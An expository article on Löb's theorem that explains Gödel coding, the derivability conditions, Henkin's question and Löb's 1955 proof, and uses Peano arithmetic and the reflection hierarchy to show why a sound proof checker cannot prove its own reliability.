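# Löb's theorem and why an error-free checker cannot certify itself

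## What it means for a checker to check itself

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Hugo Löb published it in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). Roughly, a system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it already proves. This limit holds even for systems that never prove anything false. The theorem also interests people who write proof-checking software or think about programs that rewrite themselves, because both groups would like a checker that could establish its own reliability.

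### Formal systems and proof checkers

A formal system, or theory, consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a formal system to have a mechanical method for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore decide whether a given finite list of sentences is a proof.

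The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, for the step from each number to the next, for addition and for multiplication, together with the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the property passes from every number to the next, then every number has it. Induction contributes infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but recognising one of them is a routine task. With S(x) for the number after x, two of the axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). They suffice for a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

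1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), an instance of the second axiom.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), an instance of the first.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), from lines 1 and 2, by putting equals for equals.

A proof checker is a program that goes through such a list line by line and, after finitely many steps, accepts or rejects it. It does not look for proofs. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test of whether a list is a proof with a test of whether a formula is a theorem, which systems as strong as PA usually lack. One can search for a proof of P by feeding the checker every possible list in turn. The search will reach a proof if there is one, but otherwise it never ends.

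Real checkers have bugs and may accept lists that are not proofs. The theory starts with an ideal checker that implements some formal system T exactly, so the sentences it can accept are just the theorems of T. Such a checker errs only if T proves something false.

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

The sentences of PA are about numbers, so PA can prove things about proofs only if proofs are encoded as numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to do this for his incompleteness theorems of 1931. His method gives each symbol of the language a number, which turns a formula into a sequence of numbers. It then raises successive primes to those numbers and multiplies the results to get a single code number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* assigns 1 to the symbol 0 and 5 to the symbol =. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1,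 and its code number is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising 2430 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so encoding their code numbers in the same way gives the whole proof a code number too, usually an enormous one.

A calculation can determine whether the number n codes a proof of the formula with code number m, just as it can determine whether n divides m. The language of arithmetic contains a formula, usually written Prf(n, m), that represents this calculation. If n codes a proof of formula m, T proves Prf(n, m), and if it does not, T proves the negation of Prf(n, m).

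For any sentence P, □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P in T". So □(0 = 0) means that some number stands in a complicated arithmetical relation to 2430, the code number of 0 = 0. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, cautions that □P contains the numeral for P's code number, not P itself.

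□P means that there is a number coding a proof of P in T. If P has a proof, T can prove □P by a calculation on that proof's code number. If P has no proof, T can rule out any particular number as the code of one, but no finite calculation rules out every number, and T may be unable to prove ¬□P even though it is true.

### Soundness, consistency and completeness

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. For a proof checker, soundness means an error rate of zero. PA is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states that all the sentences provable in PA are true of the natural numbers.

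Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Logicians often pick one absurdity, such as 0 ≠ 0, write it ⊥, and express the consistency of T as ¬□⊥, "no number codes a proof of ⊥". A sound system is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. For example, a system with the ordinary laws of logic and the single axiom 0 = 1 is unsound, because the axiom is false of the natural numbers. It is still consistent, because the axiom would be true in a world that contained only one object.

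A system is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition without multiplication, is complete. PA is not, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, neither is any consistent formal system that contains a certain modest amount of arithmetic. For some sentences, a checker for an incomplete system accepts no proof of either the sentence or its negation. This is not an error, because it doesn't involve accepting anything false.

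### A fact, an outside proof and a theorem of one's own

If a checker for T makes no errors, that is a fact about T whether or not anyone can prove it.

Even if a checker is error-free, it is a further claim that someone else can show this. One way is to prove a theorem in another system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using transfinite induction up to an infinite number called ε₀. This principle extends ordinary induction beyond the natural numbers, and PA cannot prove it. Another way is to run the checker on many cases with known answers and count the mistakes. But such a test leaves the untried cases open, and a proof in a stronger system is unlikely to persuade a reader who already doubted the weaker one.

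The claim that T can itself prove that T makes no errors is a separate claim, about which sentences are theorems of T. An inconsistent system proves every sentence of its language, including the sentence that states its own consistency. For this reason, *The Unprovability of Consistency* treats a system's proof of its own consistency as no evidence that the system is consistent. PA, by contrast, makes no errors, and mathematicians have proved its consistency by means outside PA, but PA itself cannot prove it.

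Löb's theorem concerns only what a system can prove about itself. It does not determine whether the system makes errors or what others can show about it. People easily forget this when they hear that a checker "cannot be verified".

### The reflection principle

How would T express its own soundness? The obvious candidate is a single sentence, "everything that T proves is true". But that sentence needs a formula for truth, and by a theorem of Alfred Tarski the language of T contains no formula that would serve for all its own sentences. Logicians use a schema instead, the reflection principle:

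□P → P

For each sentence P, the instance is "if T proves P, then P." Together, these instances form the general certificate a checker would need to certify itself.

The principle "if T proves P, then P" looks harmless. If T is sound, every instance of it is true. Each instance is only a conditional, so it does not seem to commit T to P. Some instances are trivial, since once T has proved P, it can prove any conditional whose conclusion is P. Everyone who relies on a checker also reasons this way when they conclude P because the checker accepted a proof of P.

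A rule of the same shape is safe for PA. Whenever PA proves □P, it also proves P, because PA is sound, so □P is true and a proof of P exists. This does not guarantee that PA proves the implication □P → P. With ⊥ for P, the implication becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Anything that proves every instance of reflection for T therefore proves that T is consistent.

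### The derivability conditions and the two theorems

Löb's argument uses only three properties of □. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had worked with a clumsier set of conditions in 1939, and Löb himself listed five, of which logicians now keep three:

1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
2. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. T proves □P → □□P.

These are the derivability conditions. By the first, whenever P has a proof, T can repeat the check of that proof in arithmetic and conclude that P is provable. This rule about what T proves is different from the implication P → □P, which means that if P is true, it has a proof. T does not prove that implication in general.

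The second condition requires T to prove that a proof of P → Q and a proof of P can always be combined into a proof of Q. Writing one after the other and adding Q as the last line gives the combined proof.

The third condition requires T itself to prove what the first asserts, that if P has a proof, then □P has one as well. For PA, the first two conditions are quick to establish, but the third takes about a dozen pages of detailed proof.

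None of the conditions concerns how often T is wrong. They require that T can prove basic facts about its own proofs, and a system meets them if it can prove enough elementary arithmetic. Predicates other than provability can also meet them. In PA, the formula "x is the code number of a sentence" meets all three, although it has nothing to do with proofs. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that the theorem holds for every predicate that satisfies the conditions, whatever that predicate was meant to express.

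Löb's theorem then runs as follows. Let T be a formal system that contains enough arithmetic, with a □ that meets the three conditions. For any sentence P:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The converse is the trivial case above, so T proves the instance of reflection for a sentence exactly when it proves the sentence itself. "Enough arithmetic" means somewhat less than PA but a good deal more than Presburger arithmetic. The proof takes about a dozen lines and uses a sentence that refers, in effect, to its own provability.

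Löb's theorem is related to Gödel's better-known second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In the notation above, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Gödel's theorem also gives a more telling example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, one can add □⊥, the false sentence that PA is inconsistent, to PA as an axiom without producing a contradiction. A checker for the resulting system would never accept both a sentence and its negation, but it would still accept some false sentences. Consistency therefore does not guarantee an error rate of zero, and reflection better expresses what a self-certifying checker would have to prove.

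### What it means for self-verification to fail

PA does not prove the sentence 0 = 1. The corresponding instance of reflection, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", is true because its first half is false. But PA does not prove this instance, since by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1. The same holds for every other sentence that PA does not prove, including true ones.

The checker T cannot certify itself in general, because it does not prove every instance of □P → P. If T is sound, it does not refute the missing instances either, because they are true. T's individual verdicts still stand, and T can confirm each of them, since by the first derivability condition it proves □P whenever it proves P. But T cannot prove □P → P for any sentence P that it does not prove.

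## Henkin's sentence and Löb's proof of 1955

Löb found his theorem while answering a question about an odd sentence. The American logician Leon Henkin had put the question to readers of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in June 1952.

### "I am not provable" and "I am provable"

The question grew out of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, whose proof uses a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Informally, G means "I am not provable". A sentence like G, which T proves equivalent to a statement about its own code number, is called a fixed point. Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, records that Gödel constructed only this fixed point in 1931 and that J. Barkley Rosser stated the general result in 1939. The general result is that for any property a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that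 property.

If T proves G, then it also proves □G by the first derivability condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when T does not prove it, G is true.

Henkin's sentence H drops the "not". T proves H ↔ □H, so H means "I am provable". The same reasoning no longer settles whether T proves H, because it yields no contradiction either way. If T proves H, then T also proves □H, and the two agree. If T does not prove H, then □H and H are both false, and T has merely failed to prove a falsehood. Similarly, one can call the English sentence "This sentence is true" either true or false without contradicting oneself.

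Henkin asked whether H is provable or independent, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it. He did not ask whether T might refute H, and Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, think he probably saw that it could not. If T refuted H, it would prove ¬□H, the statement that H has no proof in T. Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, T would in effect have proved its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do by Gödel's second theorem.

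Henkin asked specifically about a formula that "expresses the proposition" that the formula with a certain code number is provable, where the number is the formula's own. He required more than equivalence between a sentence and its own provability, because some sentences meet that condition trivially. For example, T proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0), so it proves the two equivalent, which makes 0 = 0 a fixed point of □. The first reply Henkin received depended on the meaning of "expresses".

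### Kreisel's reply

Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that whether Henkin's sentence is provable depends on which formula expresses provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability in T if T proves it of exactly those numbers that code theorems of T. He then found two formulas that meet this condition, one with a provable Henkin sentence and one with a refutable Henkin sentence.

Henkin suggested simpler examples, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes. For the refutable one, let Bew(x) be the ordinary formula for "x codes a provable sentence". By Gödel's technique one can find a term t, a name for a number, whose value is the code number of this sentence:

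t ≠ t and Bew(t)

Let Bew\*(x) be the formula "x ≠ t and Bew(x)". Substituting t for x gives the sentence displayed above, whose code number is t. So Bew\*(t) attributes the property Bew\* to itself, and T refutes it because its first conjunct is t ≠ t.

Bew\* still passes Kreisel's test. For every sentence except the displayed one, the extra clause x ≠ t is true and provable, so it changes nothing. The displayed sentence is refutable, so a consistent T proves neither it nor Bew\* of it. The provable example works the same way, with "x = t or Bew(x)" as the formula and "t = t or Bew(t)" as the sentence.

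In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if both are true of the same sentences. The direct way to express provability is the formula "there is a number that codes a proof of x", and Kreisel's paper gave no indication whether the Henkin sentence for that formula is provable.

Kreisel's example has a second weakness. In *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (2023), Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye call his refutable sentence accidental, because it refers to itself only through the term t, which was put in the formula beforehand. If Bew is an ordinary provability formula, applying Gödel's systematic construction to Bew\* gives a different sentence, which T proves. They add that Kreisel regretted not pursuing the question further.

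His reply showed that two formulas can be true of exactly the same sentences and still behave differently in T's proofs. Settling Henkin's question therefore requires knowing what T can prove about its provability formula, as well as which sentences the formula is true of.

### Löb's five conditions

Löb, who was at the University of Leeds, presented his solution at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954 and published it the following year in a paper of four pages. He worked with the direct formula that Henkin had in mind. His result covers a system of arithmetic from Hilbert and Bernays's textbook and any other system that obeys the ordinary rules of logic, can define a certain substitution function and meets five conditions. In the notation used here they are:

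| Löb's number | Condition | Place in the modern list |
|---|---|---|
| I | T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | Second derivability condition |
| II | If Q is derivable from P, then T proves □P → □Q | None: it follows from I and IV |
| III | For each recursive (mechanically computable) term f(x), T proves f(x) = 0 → □(f(x) = 0) | None: Löb needs it only to prove V |
| IV | If T proves P, then T proves □P | First derivability condition |
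| V | T proves □P → □□P | Third derivability condition |

Hilbert and Bernays had already shown that their system meets the first four. Löb added the fifth and derived it from II and III. One can write □P as "for some x, f(x) = 0", where f is a calculation that gives 0 when x codes a proof of P. By III, T proves that if f(x) = 0 for some x, then the equation for that x is provable. The equation implies "for some x, f(x) = 0", which is □P, so by II, if the equation is provable, □P is provable too. This gives □P → □□P. The derivation is short because III contains the laborious part, a proof inside T that T can reproduce any such calculation.

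### The proof

Let S be any sentence for which T proves □S → S. To show that T proves S, Löb uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S".

To construct L, he takes a function that I shall not need beyond this step, here written sub(k, n).

 If k is the code number of an expression containing the variable a, then sub(k, n) is the code number of the expression that results from putting the numeral for n in place of a. Now take the formula

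□(sub(a, a)) → S

where □ applies directly to a code number. This formula has a code number of its own, f. Putting f for a gives

□(sub(f, f)) → S

By the definition of sub, the code number of this last sentence is sub(f, f), which is the number that appears inside it. So its first half means that the whole sentence is provable. This sentence is L, and T proves L ↔ (□L → S).

Löb first observes that if L is a theorem, so is S. For if T proves L, then T proves □L by the first derivability condition, and L and □L together yield S. This is an argument about T from outside. It relies only on facts about provability that T can itself prove, so T can carry out the same argument and arrive at □L → □S. The full proof, with each line a theorem of T, runs:

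1. L ↔ (□L → S), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → S), from line 1 by the first and second conditions.
3. □(□L → S) → (□□L → □S), by the second condition.
4. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
5. □L → □S, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. □S → S, the hypothesis.
7. □L → S, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by the first condition.
10. S, from lines 7 and 9.

Line 2 combines two steps. Line 1 contains the implication L → (□L → S). By the first condition, this implication is provably provable, and the second condition then distributes □ over its two halves.

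The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 6. Lines 1 to 5 hold for every sentence S, true or false, and establish □L → □S. The next step requires T to prove □S → S, which the three conditions do not guarantee.

When S is 0 = 1, the sentence L means "if I am provable, then 0 = 1", which amounts to "I am not provable". L is then Gödel's sentence G, and line 5 is T's proof that if G is provable, T is inconsistent. The argument stops there in PA, because PA cannot prove line 6 for 0 = 1.

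None of the ten lines assumes that T is sound, or even consistent. The proof shows how to turn any proof of □S → S into a proof of S, whether or not T has false theorems. Lowering a checker's error rate therefore does not exempt it from the theorem.

### The answer to Henkin's question

For Henkin's sentence H, "I am provable," T proves H ↔ □H. T therefore proves □H → H, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with H for S. By the theorem, T proves H, and if T is sound, H is also true.

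The answer holds for every fixed point of □, however one constructs it, as long as □ meets the three conditions. Halbach and Visser remark that nobody could have expected this in 1952, since Henkin had left open the choice of system, coding and provability formula, and such choices do affect the answers to similar questions. Under the three conditions, every Henkin sentence is provable, and therefore provably equivalent to 0 = 0, the trivial example Henkin had wanted to set aside. Gödel's sentences are also provably equivalent to one another, since each is provably equivalent to the consistency of T.

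Löb's theorem does not apply to Kreisel's Bew\* because Bew\* violates the second condition. Here R is his refutable sentence Bew\*(t), and ⊥ is, as before, an absurdity. The implication ⊥ → R is a theorem of logic, so T proves that Bew\* applies to it. If the second condition held, T would also prove that if Bew\* applies to ⊥, it applies to R. But the claim that Bew\* applies to R is R itself, which T refutes. T would therefore prove that Bew\* does not apply to ⊥. Since Bew\* agrees with ordinary provability for ⊥, T would have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

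### The referee's part

Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence. In a footnote, he credits the more general formulation, now called Löb's theorem, to an unnamed referee. Albert Visser later asked Kreisel who the referee was, and Kreisel replied that it must have been Henkin. Visser then asked Henkin, who had posed the original problem, and Henkin confirmed that he was the referee.

The general theorem matters for self-certification because it covers the reflection principle for every sentence of the language, while the special case concerns a sentence that no user of a proof checker would ever submit. Gödel had already remarked in 1933 that no system containing arithmetic can prove reflection for all sentences, because the instance for 0 ≠ 0 amounts to consistency. His remark did not rule out a system that proves reflection for every sentence except absurdities and the like.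 Löb's theorem rules this out by showing that a system can prove reflection only for the sentences it proves.

### A paradox without "not"

At the end of the paper Löb applies his method to ordinary language, again at the referee's suggestion. He starts from an arbitrary sentence A and forms a sentence B, "If this sentence is true, then so is A." For example, A can be "all numbers are prime", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017). Suppose B is true. Then it is the case that if B is true, all numbers are prime. Since B is true by supposition, all numbers are prime. This argument proves "if B is true, then all numbers are prime" without relying on the supposition. That sentence is B itself, so B is true, and therefore all numbers are prime.

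The argument works for any A. It differs from the liar paradox, which starts from "This sentence is not true" and ends in a contradiction. Getting from there to an arbitrary conclusion requires a further rule, that everything follows from a contradiction, which some logicians reject. Löb's paradox doesn't need this rule because its "if ... then" leads directly to A. He points out that one can therefore use the paradox to test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no symbol for negation, where the usual definition, proving both P and not-P, does not apply.

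Haskell Curry had published a related paradox using properties in 1942, and logicians now name the whole family after him. Peter Geach and Löb, both in 1955, were the first to derive such a paradox from principles about truth alone. Löb arrived at his paradox after his theorem, whereas Gödel had turned a familiar paradox about truth into a theorem about provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox* cites Johan van Benthem's comment on this "strange anti-parallel" with Gödel.

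The sentence B is L with "true" in place of "provable", and the two arguments are nearly parallel. They differ at the step from the sentence's being true or provable to what it expresses. For truth, this step needs no extra premise: if B is true, then if B is true, A. Dropping the repetition gives "if B is true, A", and the rest follows. For provability, the corresponding step from □L to L would be an instance of the reflection principle, which T cannot assume. T can infer only that □L → S is provable, so Löb's proof reaches □S where the paradox reaches A. Getting from □S to S requires the hypothesis at line 6, □S → S. The paradox needs no such hypothesis, so every sentence comes out true, whereas Löb's proof applies only to sentences S for which T proves □S → S.

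By the theorem of Tarski's mentioned earlier, arithmetic has no formula that behaves as the paradox requires truth to behave. It does have a formula for provability, which Löb's proof uses, and it contains sentences like L. A consistent T does not prove every instance of reflection. If it did, lines 1 to 10 would work for every S, and T would prove everything.

The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), objects that the two cases are less alike than the standard account suggests. Those who block the paradox usually deny that the principle "P is true if and only if P" holds for all sentences. But every instance of □P → P is true if the axioms of T are, and an axiom system for arithmetic ought to capture the truths of arithmetic. Priest infers that we should want a system that proves every such instance, and that some step of Löb's proof has to fail in that system. He suspects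 either contraction, the step that drops a repeated condition, or modus ponens, the step from P and P → Q to Q.

Systems of the second kind exist. They prove every truth of arithmetic and every instance of reflection, but they do not prove every sentence, because in their logic a contradiction does not imply everything. They also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation, and modus ponens fails in them. It is unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence. A checker that relied on such a system would not be error-free by the standard of soundness used here, because it would accept both a sentence and its negation, and one of the two is false of the natural numbers. Priest's systems do show that the theorem depends on its background logic, which most presentations take for granted.

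### The theorem inside the system

T can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if T proves the instance of reflection for P, then T proves P. This can be proved by formalising the ten lines above, but Halbach and Visser give a shorter proof that applies Löb's theorem to the formula itself, here called Q. By the theorem, T proves Q if it proves □Q → Q, so assume □Q and □(□P → P), the first half of Q. The third condition turns the second assumption into □□(□P → P). Combining this with □Q by the second condition gives □□P. Combining □□P with □(□P → P), again by the second condition, gives □P, the second half of Q. So T proves □Q → Q, and therefore Q.

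This formula is the characteristic axiom of provability logic, which studies □ using modal logic, the logic of words such as "necessarily". The standard system, GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has the laws of propositional logic, the first two derivability conditions and Löb's formula. Dick de Jongh showed that the third condition follows from these, so it need not be an axiom.

A formula of GL contains letters such as P and Q, and it becomes a sentence of arithmetic when we replace the letters with arithmetical sentences and read □ as provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained from it in this way. Löb's formula, together with the more elementary principles, therefore yields every general law of this form that PA can prove about its own provability. A mechanical procedure can decide whether GL proves a given formula,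 but no such procedure exists for deciding whether PA proves a given sentence.

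## An error-free checker: Peano arithmetic asked to vouch for its own proofs

A checker that implements PA exactly accepts only true sentences, so every instance of □P → P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it already proves P. Three sentences of arithmetic show what this means for a user who wants a certificate before relying on the checker.

### A truth, a falsehood and a conjecture

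PA proves 2 + 2 = 4 in a few lines. It therefore also proves □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4, because a conditional follows from its conclusion. This certificate is genuine but useless, because the user wanted it to infer that 2 + 2 = 4 is true from the fact that the checker accepted a proof of it, and anyone who can prove the certificate in PA can prove 2 + 2 = 4 in PA without it.

Because PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, the instance □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5 is equivalent within PA to ¬□(2 + 2 = 5), the statement that no number codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. This statement is true, but as with 0 = 1, PA could prove it only if PA also proved 2 + 2 = 5. So PA cannot prove that its checker will never accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

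PA can still vouch for candidate proofs one at a time. For every sentence P and every particular n, it proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, PA proves P. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't. Either way, the conditional follows. Logicians call this the small reflection principle. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) point out in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that even a very weak arithmetic proves that all these instances are provable. PA generally cannot prove the single sentence that covers every n at once. Someone who submits one finished proof at a time never needs that sentence, but a certificate issued in advance would have to include it.

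Goldbach's conjecture (C), that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is unsettled. The instance □C → C means that if the checker ever accepts a proof of C, then C is true. If PA proves C, the instance is provable and as useless as the one for 2 + 2 = 4. If C is false, some even number is a counterexample, which PA can verify by calculation, so the case is like that of 2 + 2 = 5. If C is true but not provable in PA, the instance is also true but not provable in PA. Any proof of the instance in PA would yield a proof of C.

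Outside PA, the same certificate requires only the assumption that PA is consistent. If C were false, PA would refute it by calculating with the counterexample, so a consistent PA would not prove C. Hence if PA proves C, C is true. PA can carry out this argument once it has ¬□⊥ as an additional axiom. The argument works for any sentence that, like Goldbach's conjecture, claims that all numbers pass some mechanical test.

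### Why one refutable theorem brings in all the others

PA's theorems are closed under deduction, meaning that whatever follows from them by logic is also a theorem. If PA proved 2 + 2 = 5, it would also prove "2 + 2 = 5 or Q" for any sentence Q. Since PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, Q would follow. PA would therefore prove every sentence of its language.

Someone who once writes 2 + 2 = 5 does not go on to accept every sentence, and neither does a program with a bug, because nothing forces their verdicts to be closed under deduction. But a formal system with classical logic proves everything if it proves one sentence that it also refutes. A false theorem that the system does not refute can do less damage, as an example below shows.

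The argument above can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that □(2 + 2 = 5) and □⊥ are equivalent. The certificate for 2 + 2 = 5 is therefore as strong as a proof of consistency.

### From Löb's theorem to Gödel's and back

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. By propositional logic, T then proves □⊥ → ⊥, the instance of reflection for ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

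The derivation in the other direction starts with a sentence P for which T proves □P → P and uses a second system, U, whose axioms are those of T plus ¬P.

1. T proves □P → P, by hypothesis. So U proves it too.
2. U has ¬P as an axiom, so U proves ¬□P, "T does not prove P".
3. Adding ¬P to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves P. This is an elementary fact about proofs, and T can prove it.
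4. From lines 2 and 3, U proves that U is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.
6. By the fact in line 3, T proves P.

Gödel's theorem applies to U because U contains all of T's arithmetic and adds only one axiom. When P is Goldbach's conjecture, U is PA plus the assumption that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Proving the certificate for Goldbach's conjecture in PA would therefore amount to proving in U that U is consistent.

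Each theorem thus follows from the other, although Löb's looks stronger because it covers every sentence. But deriving Löb's theorem for T requires Gödel's theorem for every system formed by adding a single axiom to T.

### Why an error rate of zero changes nothing

None of the premises of Löb's proof is about truth. Accuracy could exempt a checker from the theorem only by making one of those premises fail, but PA is perfectly accurate and satisfies them all, so the theorem applies to it.

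A sound system cannot prove every instance of □φ → φ. It does not prove ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove □⊥ → ⊥ either. Only a system that proves every sentence of its language proves every instance.

A system that was both sound and complete could prove its whole reflection principle, but Gödel's first theorem rules out such a system. Suppose T were one, and take any sentence P that it does not prove. Then ¬□P is true, so T would prove it, and □P → P would follow by logic. The certificates PA lacks are truths it fails to prove, and having no false theorems does not help it prove them.

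### Three systems compared

PA + □⊥ adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, so it is unsound, but it is still consistent. PA + 0 = 1 is inconsistent, because PA refutes 0 = 1. In the table, "own" means that □ refers to proofs in the system named at the top of the column.

| | PA | PA + □⊥ | PA + 0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it prove anything false? | No | Yes, for example □⊥ | Yes, every false sentence |
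| Does it prove its own consistency? | No | No, it proves its own inconsistency | Yes |
| Which instances of its own reflection principle does it prove? | Those for its theorems | Those for its theorems | All |
| Which of these instances does it refute? | None | Those for sentences it refutes | All |

The middle column, PA + □⊥, is the least familiar. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA + □⊥, so from "PA proves a contradiction" this system proves that it proves a contradiction itself, and therefore that it proves every sentence. It thus proves □P for any P, which makes □P → P equivalent to P. Proving the certificate for P is therefore the same task in this system as proving P.

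PA + □⊥ also proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA, yet for each particular number, it proves that the number does not. It never proves a contradiction, because no finite proof can rule out all the numbers one by one.

Dropping the false axiom □⊥ from PA + □⊥ leaves PA and removes infinitely many false theorems, but the rule for certificates stays the same. Only the inconsistent system in the last column proves its whole reflection principle, and it also refutes every instance. Any system that meets the derivability conditions and proves its whole reflection principle is inconsistent.

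### What a million checks can show

People who rely on a checker usually have a different kind of evidence. Suppose a checker has a fixed probability p of error on each proof. The chance that n independent checks contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million checks, this is 5% when p is about 0.000003, so a million checks without an error give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3 in a million.

Löb's theorem allows evidence from tests, because a test is not a proof in PA of PA's reflection principle. The theorem also does not require the checker to assign a probability to its own soundness, which is a different project. PA can prove finite statements of this kind about itself, such as "no number below one million codes a proof of 0 = 1", by checking each number.

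The bound holds only if the test cases come from the same source as the proofs people will submit later and someone can recognise a wrong verdict. Under those conditions, the test is good at finding bugs in a program, but it provides weaker evidence that PA itself is sound. Yudkowsky (2008), in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, takes PA to be trustworthy because nobody has ever found it proving something false of the natural numbers. That long record covers only proofs that people or machines could write down. If the shortest proof of a contradiction in PA were longer than any proof anyone will ever produce, no sample of ordinary proofs would contain it. Since PA could prove every sentence from one contradiction, a clean record on short proofs cannot establish that only a small proportion of its theorems are false.

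### A stronger system and the regress

A proof of PA's soundness from outside PA can cover proofs of every length. We add to PA a predicate "true" for sentences of arithmetic, with axioms that determine the truth of a complex sentence from the truth of simpler ones. For example, ¬P is true exactly when P is not, and "every x has property F" is true exactly when F holds of each number. We also allow induction for properties that mention truth. The new system can then prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is therefore true.

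The result is a single sentence, the global reflection principle for PA. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) distinguishes it from uniform reflection, which needs no truth predicate. Uniform reflection has one instance for each property φ, namely that for every number x, if the system proves φ of x, then φ holds of x. Local reflection is the schema □P → P for single sentences, and according to Łełyk and Nicolai, uniform reflection is strictly stronger.

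A proof of PA's consistency cannot come from a system weaker than PA. David Hilbert had hoped to secure strong mathematical theories by proving their consistency in a weak system that dealt only with finite combinations of symbols. But PA proves everything that any part of it proves, so if PA does not prove its own consistency, no part of PA proves it either. Any system that does prove it must have an axiom that PA does not prove.

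The simplest such system, which Yudkowsky calls PA+1, is PA together with all instances of □P → P, where □ still means provability in PA. All its axioms are true, so it is sound, and it proves that PA is consistent. But Löb's theorem also applies to PA+1, so it proves "if PA+1 proves P, then P" only when P is already a theorem of PA+1. Adding the missing instances gives PA+2, and the theorem applies to that system too.

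The sequence continues past the finite stages. Combining PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on gives a single system whose axioms a machine can still recognise, so it cannot prove its own reflection principle either. This system also has a successor. Mathematicians number these stages with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers as ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows a similar sequence, using consistency statements instead of reflection, up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, where no description of the union of the earlier systems would let a machine check proofs.

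Alan Turing began the study of these sequences in 1939, hoping to overcome incompleteness in stages. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that adding uniform reflection at each stage makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable somewhere along a suitable sequence. But one can describe the infinite stages in many ways, and finding a description that yields a given truth can be as hard as establishing the truth itself, so Feferman's theorem gives no mechanical checker for all of arithmetic. Later work restricts the sequence to stages that earlier stages can justify. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* discusses one such hierarchy, built on arithmetic with a truth predicate, which stops yielding new theorems at an ordinal called Γ₀.

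### Adding reflection for oneself

Adding a reflection principle for the new system itself avoids the regress but makes the system inconsistent. Yudkowsky uses the name Self-PA for PA plus the axiom □P → P for every P, where □ means provability from all of these axioms, including the new ones. This definition looks circular, but the technique that produces Gödel's sentence makes it precise. Self-PA proves every instance of its own reflection principle because the instances are axioms, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence.

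Adding true sentences to PA cannot produce a contradiction, since all the axioms remain true of the natural numbers. Self-PA proves ⊥, so some of its new axioms must be false. One of these is □⊥ → ⊥, which means that Self-PA proves no contradiction. The corresponding axiom of PA+1 looks similar but means that PA proves no contradiction, which is true.

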